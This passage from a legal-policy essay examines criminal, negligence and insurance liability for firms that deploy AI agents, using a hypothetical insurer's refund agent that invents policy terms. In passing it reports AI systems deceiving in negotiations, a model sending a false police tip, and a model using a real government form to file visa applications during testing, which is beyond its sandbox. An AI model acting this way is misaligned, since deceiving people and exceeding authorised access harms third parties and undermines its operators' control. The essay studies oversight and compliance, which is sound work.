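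In a harder, intermediate case, the insurer's directors might decide before launch not to test the agent because the results "could create problems". That is a deliberate step, but the Supreme Court's test also requires them to believe it highly probable that the agent is cheating customers. Gervais and Nay would let courts infer guilt when a firm could have investigated how an opaque system behaves under stress but declined to. That seems too generous to prosecutors if the directors had no particular reason for suspicion. Their decision looks more like recklessness, which doesn't require a belief that the wrong is probable.

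Gervais and Nay expect recklessness to become the usual standard for agents in high-risk areas. In their experiments, negotiating agents used deception to get better terms, and they argue such findings make it harder for firms to say they were unaware of the danger. But a director who should have read the research and didn't is only negligent. Many fraud offences also require more than recklessness. The federal health care fraud statute, for example, applies to people who act "knowingly and willfully", so it might not cover a hospital executive who merely knew that a billing agent was risky.

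A firm can also divide knowledge among its staff. One employee reads the complaints, another knows the policy terms and a third sets the agent's goals, so nobody sees the whole fraud. Some US courts have combined what different employees knew, as in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). But the article on Mondaq cites a 2009 appeals court decision under which a company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Combining what employees knew may show that the insurer had the facts, but it doesn't easily show that anyone intended to cheat.

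Legislatures could close some of these gaps by lowering the required state of mind. The same article suggests extending the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, under which executives can be guilty of minor food and drug offences even if they didn't know of the violation. Gervais and Nay prefer endangerment offences, which would punish a dangerous deployment before it hurts anyone. They would limit these offences to high-risk settings, which probably wouldn't include an agent that pays refunds of up to $200.

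### The UK's failure-to-prevent-fraud offence

UK law combines the two theories by requiring a guilty mind in one person and judging the firm by its precautions. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been criminally liable if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Parliament modelled this offence on its earlier ones of failing to prevent bribery and tax evasion, according to Gateley's *Corporate criminal liability*. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets.

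The prosecutor doesn't have to show that any director or senior manager knew of the fraud. The organisation must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, by showing either that its procedures were reasonable or that it was reasonable to have none. A court that accepts this defence must acquit, whereas a compliance programme in the US doesn't normally provide a defence.

The Home Office's official guidance on the offence, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), warns that it will rarely be reasonable for a firm that needs this defence not to have assessed the risk of fraud. Courts may also reject an assessment that is out of date. A firm that decides not to guard against a particular risk should record the decision and who made it. The guidance mentions new technologies such as AI among the possible opportunities for fraud.

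The insurer's programme would need some additions for the UK. The guidance expects commitment from senior management, a risk assessment, proportionate procedures, checks on business partners, training, and regular review. Even full compliance doesn't guarantee a defence. WilmerHale adds that firms should keep testing their AI controls against realistic failures and make sure supplier contracts let them audit AI content. The monthly sample of refusals would be some of the insurer's best evidence here, although an intent rule gives it a reason to avoid collecting one.

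### Whether an agent's act could trigger the offence

The insurer's AI agent probably can't commit the underlying fraud. Under section 199(1), as Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025) quotes it, the fraud must be committed by "a person who is associated with the body" and who intends to benefit it. The section covers agents, which the Home Office says typically include anyone with authority to make contracts for the organisation. Software isn't a legal person, though, even if refund software seems to fit that description. Fraud by false representation also requires dishonesty, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human was dishonest.

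WilmerHale gives an example of how a human could supply the state of mind that liability requires. An AI system drafts a stock market announcement that describes a contract as signed. The finance director knows that it is still under negotiation but approves the text anyway, assuming that he can blame the system if anyone complains. A court would ask whether ordinary decent people would call this dishonest, given what he knew, and it would make little difference that the software wrote the sentence.

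The same reasoning could apply to the claims manager. English fraud law covers a statement that a person knows is *or might be* untrue, so he could be liable without being certain that the agent was inventing terms. If he saw the complaints and left the agent running because refusals helped the insurer's results, a prosecutor could argue that he was making false statements through it. The prosecutor would have to prove the manager's fraud beyond reasonable doubt, but wouldn't necessarily have to charge him.

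According to the Home Office, a company is associated with an organisation if it provides services *on its behalf*, but not if it provides services *to* it. The insurer's supplier is probably not associated with the insurer if it only rents out the refund software. If it ran the whole refund desk in the insurer's name, its own dishonesty could expose the insurer to prosecution.

So the UK offence only partly removes the incentive to stay ignorant. If no human committed fraud, the insurer needs no defence, however badly it supervised the agent. But a company with hundreds of employees can't be sure that none of them will exploit the agent's mistakes, so it has a reason to look for those mistakes.

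### A similar offence for AI firms

Darryl Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, proposes in Tech Policy Press an offence that does not require a guilty human. A company would commit the offence if it developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold, unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover test runs like the one that ended in the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover the insurer, which deployed an agent that someone else had developed.

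Slabe compares this with Diamantis's proposal to treat a company's AI as its employee and infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such patterns may be hard to prove and that the company would be guilty whatever precautions it took. He also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express.

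Slabe cites an American precedent, the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. That offence still requires wilfulness, so the precedent is weaker than it first appears. His proposal would convict a company for carelessness alone, and the company would have to disprove it. If the evidence about its precautions were evenly balanced, the company would win an ordinary negligence case but lose this criminal one. Slabe answers that the company holds the evidence. That justifies making it produce its records, but it is a weaker reason for convicting it when the records leave the matter in doubt.

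## A compliance programme designed for negligence liability

Under a negligence rule, the home insurer can't defend itself by saying nobody noticed its refund agent's invented 14-day deadline, because a court would consider what a reasonable insurer would have noticed. Checking a sample of refusals each month costs $6,000 a year, and the wrong refusals cost customers $48,000, so an insurer that skips this check clearly fails the Learned Hand test. The losses are purely financial, but the customers deal with the insurer directly and relied on false information from it, as the Air Canada passenger did.

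Not checking can still be cheaper, because few people sue over $60. Suppose that losing a class action, in which one lawsuit covers all the customers, would cost the insurer the $48,000 plus $300,000 in legal fees. Checking and then paying what it owes costs the insurer $54,000 a year, so checking saves money only if the yearly chance of losing such a case is above about 16%.

### From approval to withdrawal

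The person who approves the agent shouldn't be someone whose budget benefits from it. At the insurer, the head of risk could sign a short document that explains what the agent will do, which mistakes the insurer expects and why the benefits justify them. *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era* (Das, 2026) advises firms to keep evidence that they weighed risks and benefits before deployment, and to review AI used for financial decisions more strictly than basic chatbots. Saul (2026), who runs a team at Amazon Web Services that handles customers' security incidents, also recommends that firms list every account and key an agent uses, trace where its data goes and describe how it might fail.

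One named employee should own the agent's permissions. The refund agent needs to read emails and policies and issue refunds of up to $200, but it doesn't need to change a customer's bank details. The owner should remove access that the task doesn't require, set an expiry date for the rest, and confirm that the payment system itself blocks anything above $200.

The insurer should test the agent again whenever something important changes.

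| Change | Why the old tests no longer suffice | New test |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The new version may read the same instructions differently | Rerun 1,000 past requests with known answers |
| The agent gets a new tool | It can now do damage that it couldn't do before | Try to make it misuse the tool, and check that the system blocks it |
| The agent gets a new task, such as small damage claims | Its record on refunds is weak evidence about claims | Let it propose decisions for a month while staff make them |

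The contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance, since the insurer can't test a change it doesn't know about.

Reasonable care doesn't always require the insurer to check more refusals, even when doing so would find mistakes sooner. The $6,000 pays for 240 manual checks a year, or 20 a month, at $25 each. Suppose an update causes a new mistake that affects one refusal in 50. To have a 95% chance of finding it immediately, the insurer would need to check about 150 refusals (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰), at a cost of $3,750. The ordinary monthly sample has a 33% chance of finding it, so detection would take three months on average, during which customers would lose about $1,200. Negligence law therefore wouldn't require the larger check. But if the agent handled claims worth $6,000 each, customers would lose $120,000 over the same period, and the insurer would be careless not to pay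 for the larger check.

Someone must be able to stop the agent at any hour without asking the claims manager. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system failed. It recommends deciding before deployment what to do with the system during that time. The insurer already has a good interim plan. The agent would keep paying refunds, but every proposed refusal would go to a person.

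The approval document should also set the conditions for withdrawing the agent. It might require withdrawal if more than 5% of sampled refusals are wrong two months in a row, if the supplier stops fixing the model, or if the permissions owner leaves and is not replaced. On the day of withdrawal, the insurer should cancel every key the agent used, because another agent could find an old key, as happened at PocketOS.

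### Why care must continue after launch

A firm that chose its agent carefully can still be careless later if it doesn't monitor the agent. The Supreme Court held similarly for pension trustees in *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), where it said their duty to monitor investments and remove bad ones is separate from their duty to choose well at the start. Trustees owe more care than an ordinary business does, but the reasoning also suits an agent whose model changes several times a year.

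New warnings also change what a reasonable firm would do. Och (2026) writes in *Negligence & AI* that "what was unforeseeable one year may be deemed foreseeable the next." According to the newsletter fathomai, negligence claims over data breaches often accuse a company of ignoring known vulnerabilities. The insurer therefore needs someone to read the supplier's notices, reports of incidents with similar agents and its own customers' complaints, and to decide whether each requires a change.

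Falling prices can turn an optional precaution into a required one. Suppose that after a year of sampling and corrections, 200 of the insurer's refusals each year are still wrong, and together they cost customers $12,000. Software that compares every refusal with the customer's policy would prevent half of this loss. If the software costs $20,000 a year in 2026, the insurer can reasonably decline to buy it. If the price drops to $4,000 in 2027, the software costs less than the $6,000 it would save, and declining to buy it becomes careless. The insurer should keep a list of the precautions it has rejected and recheck their prices every year.

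Developers may have a further duty to their existing customers. Under the *Restatement*'s volume on product liability, a seller that learns of a substantial risk after the sale must warn buyers if a reasonable seller would do so. Courts consider whether the seller can identify and reach the buyers, which is sometimes hard for a lawnmower maker but easy for a company that hosts its own model.

### Records that help and records that hurt

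A firm's best protection against hindsight is a record of its decisions and the reasons for them. If the insurer wrote down in March that a larger check would cost $3,750 and save about $1,200, a jury can see that it considered the risk before anyone complained. Records also matter for causation. Och recommends tracking model versions, because updates can make it hard to tell which version caused a loss.

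But jurors may dislike the calculation itself. W. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) found that mock jurors gave companies little credit for weighing the cost of safety against lives, and sometimes punished them more for it. The danger is smaller when only a $60 refund is at stake, but a firm whose agent schedules surgery should expect a claimant's lawyer to read its figures to the jury. The firm should still do the analysis, because otherwise it would be choosing precautions without knowing which ones work.

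A record that identifies a risk but shows no follow-up is worse. If an analyst writes "agent seems to be inventing deadlines" in May and nobody replies, the note is strong evidence that the firm was careless in June. It may also support a finding of recklessness and an award of punitive damages. The firm should respond to such notes rather than discourage people from writing them. A reply could be as simple as "checked 40 refusals, found none, will look again in July".

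Ambitious policies can also harm a firm. Och warns that claimants may present a public commitment to best practices as a duty the company set itself and then breached. Courts usually treat an internal policy as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard, but an insurer that promises human review of every refusal and reviews only 20 a month gives claimants an easy argument. Och advises firms to write realistic policies that vary with the risk and that they can prove they follow.

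Das would also log which user the agent acted for, the agent's written reasoning and any data it sent outside the firm. Such a log contains private information from customers' emails, so the insurer should delete entries on a fixed schedule unless it expects a lawsuit.

### Legal privilege

In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended this to what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers, but the other side can still ask about the underlying facts. An analyst can refuse to say what she told the lawyer about the 14-day rule, but must answer if asked when she first saw it. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation.

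A firm can't make a routine report secret by sending a copy to a lawyer. After hackers stole data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over. Mandiant already had a contract to do this kind of work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, several regulators and its accountant. Target had more success keeping its work secret in 2015 because it ran two investigations of its breach, one to fix the problem and one to help its lawyers.

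English law protects a report from disclosure only if its dominant purpose was to prepare for litigation. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), a widow whose husband had died in a train collision wanted the railway's internal accident report. The House of Lords ordered its disclosure because preventing another accident had been at least as important a purpose as preparing for a lawsuit.

The insurer should therefore write its root-cause report for the people who will fix the agent, and expect a claimant to read it. It can ask its lawyers separately whether it is liable. When lawyers are in charge of everything, companies learn less about how to prevent the next data breach, because the lawyers often tell investigators not to write down their findings or recommendations. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found this by interviewing people who work on breaches (*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*,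 2023).

### Repairs after an accident

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would stop a claimant from using Railway's later change to prove negligence. It also stops claimants from using a repair to prove a defective design or the need for a warning. Most states have a similar rule.

A customer can use a new check to prove negligence only if the insurer added it before his loss. Suppose the insurer adds a check on quoted deadlines on 1 April. A customer who received a false refusal in May can rely on it, but one who received a false refusal in February can't. If the insurer removed the check in late April to save money, its earlier existence would be very damaging evidence in the May customer's case.

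The protection also has limits. Most federal courts exclude evidence of the repair but not of the investigation that led to it, so the jury may see the root-cause report even if it never hears about the new check. Courts mostly don't apply the rule to repairs by a company that isn't a defendant. If the customer sues only the insurer, the jury may hear that the supplier fixed the model afterwards.

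### Responding to an incident

Once the insurer finds the false refusals, it should first stop the agent from refusing anyone, then preserve the logs, tell the people affected and repair the fault. It should preserve the logs before making the repair because a new model version or revised instructions can make it impossible to reproduce what happened.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published detailed advice on such incidents on 16 October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, building ways to block or shut it down quickly, running drills, and strengthening containment before restarting it. Firms should also assume that agents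 will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their security.

The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An unauthorised payment can count, so it would be a control incident if the refund agent found a way to pay $5,000. It would not be one if a customer used hidden instructions to trick the agent into paying, because the agencies treat the trick as an instruction. The document defines a "near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. An attempted $5,000 payment that the bank rejected might be an example. By recording near-misses, a firm can learn about such risks without anyone losing money.

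The insurer needs to tell the supplier as well as its own customers, because the supplier's other customers may have the same problem. The insurer's own liability policy probably requires prompt notice, and the insurer can lose its cover if it reports late. If the agent has sent personal data to the wrong person, state breach laws may also require the insurer to notify customers and regulators.

### The White House notice of October 2026

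On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It was responding to Anthropic's false police tip and to a second incident, involving visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

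The task force called notification and repair "not optional", but did not say how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be. The notice is addressed to AI companies and "their models", so it probably doesn't cover an insurer that rents an agent. A claimant suing a developer could cite the notice as evidence of what the government expected, but it is much weaker than a statute.

The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police shows why delay matters. Hoefer reports that the model sent it in July, Anthropic found it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, and a long delay at that stage suggests weak monitoring, which is a question of negligence. It would look worse if the delay came after discovery, because the firm would have known and kept quiet.

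Hoefer also describes a conflict between learning from incidents and avoiding liability. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate, and a claimant needs to prove those same facts. The government may have tried to ease this conflict. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged federal agencies in November to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. But agencies can only promise to hold back their own enforcement, so a private claimant could still sue.

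### What directors must oversee

In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee the company. The standard comes from *Caremark* (1996), as the state's highest court restated it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the customers whose refunds it refused.

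This is far more lenient than negligence because the shareholders must show bad faith. A board that reads a quarterly report on the refund agent and misjudges it is safe from this kind of claim, but a board can face one if it has no way of hearing about the central risks of its business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, and the court let the case proceed because the board had no committee or regular process for food safety. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a similar claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds because the shareholders had not shown bad faith, even though the board's oversight had been poor.

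Handling customers' money lawfully is as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The insurer's board should therefore assign oversight of its AI agents to a committee, receive the sampling results regularly, and make sure serious warnings reach the directors between meetings. The minutes should record what the directors asked and what management did about it. Since *In re McDonald's* (2023), officers such as the head of claims also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

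### What liability insurers exclude and ask for

Firms can usually insure against negligence. Liability policies mostly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and California law bars insurers from covering wilful acts. But cover for careless use of AI is becoming less certain. For years, business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI-related losses by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it to the period before insurers wrote separate policies for hacking.

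In January 2026, Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Most US general liability insurers use Verisk's standard forms. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, and the term "generative AI" is broad enough to include almost any system that writes text or code. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes two narrower versions, one for personal and advertising injury and one for harm from a firm's products or completed work. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by mid-2026 a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states.

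These exclusions matter less than they appear to for the home insurer, which buys liability cover like any other business. General liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses such as wrongly refused refunds. They do cover libel as a personal injury, so the exclusion would apply if the agent told a customer's mortgage lender that the customer had committed fraud. A claim over the refunds would fall under the firm's professional liability policy. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' wording still doesn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over professional and cyber claims.

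Insurers have good reasons for caution. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI camera on a production line that passes an entire defective batch, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) describes how agents are complicating cyber insurers' definition of a hack. The insurance broker Lockton warns that human safeguards become less effective when agents carry out transactions by themselves, and that underwriting and prices may change as a result (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

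Some new insurance cover depends on how the agent performs. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) describes a start-up that has raised $40 million to insure agents assessed against a security and reliability standard, pricing risks such as invented answers and data leaks. Firms already run many agents without specific cover, so Neely's conclusion that nobody will be able to deploy an uninsurable agent seems exaggerated. But a lower premium for an agent with narrow permissions would reward the firm for that precaution before any accident happens.

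The insurer must answer a carrier's questions about its controls accurately. In 2022, Travelers sued a customer that had said it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems when it didn't, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The insurer would face the same problem if it said on its application that a person approves every refusal when staff check only 20 a month.

### Whether compliance programmes reduce harm

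The evidence from other fields is mixed, and there seems to be no good study yet of firms that use AI agents. Surgery is the clearest comparison. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a 19-item safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications, although the hospitals reported using them almost every time. Neither study was randomised, but one plausible explanation for the difference is that the first group of hospitals trained their teams and changed how they worked, while many in the second group only completed the checklist as paperwork.

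Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that leniency for firms with compliance programmes encourages them to buy the appearance of compliance. McKendall and colleagues (2002) compared large US companies' ethics programmes with their records of workplace safety violations and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations.

Outside checks have a better record. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found 9.4% fewer injuries at California workplaces that the state had chosen at random for safety inspections than at similar workplaces it hadn't inspected. This suggests that the insurer should have someone outside the claims department draw and check the monthly sample. The insurer should also prefer precautions that work even if nobody is paying attention, such as the $200 limit in the payment system, to another signature on the approval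 form.

### The two programmes compared

| | Programme for intent-based liability | Programme for negligence liability |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep staff from ordering or knowingly allowing a crime | Keep the risk of harm to a reasonable level |
| Testing | Look for prompts and goals that invite crime | Test before launch, sample every month, test again after changes |
| Logging | Who gave which instruction, and who knew of a problem | Also what the agent did, which version did it, and why the firm chose its precautions |
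| Permissions | Limit who can direct the agent | Also limit what the agent can reach |
| Escalation | Send reports of suspected crime to someone independent | Also send errors, near-misses and outside warnings to someone who can stop the agent |
| Proof | Nobody meant or knew of the harm | The firm took the precautions that were worth their cost |

Both programmes need written instructions, a named person with the power to stop the agent, logs that the agent can't alter, and a way for staff to take problems to someone above the claims manager.

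Intent and negligence rules conflict over how much the firm should try to find out. Under an intent rule, each mistake the sample uncovers gives someone at the insurer knowledge that a prosecutor could later use, but under a negligence rule, failing to take the sample is itself a fault. Written doubts create the same conflict because they may show knowledge under an intent rule and reasonable care under a negligence rule.

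A firm exposed to both kinds of law should build the negligence programme and add the controls on prompts, goals and bonuses that intent liability calls for. Finding a mistake and promptly correcting it helps under either rule. Finding mistakes and leaving them uncorrected is dangerous, because the sampling results are then evidence of both knowledge and carelessness. Each finding therefore needs a named person who must, by a deadline of perhaps five working days, fix the problem, restrict the agent or record why neither is necessary. If the insurer doesn't have enough staff to meet that deadline, it should let the agent pay refunds but not refuse them.
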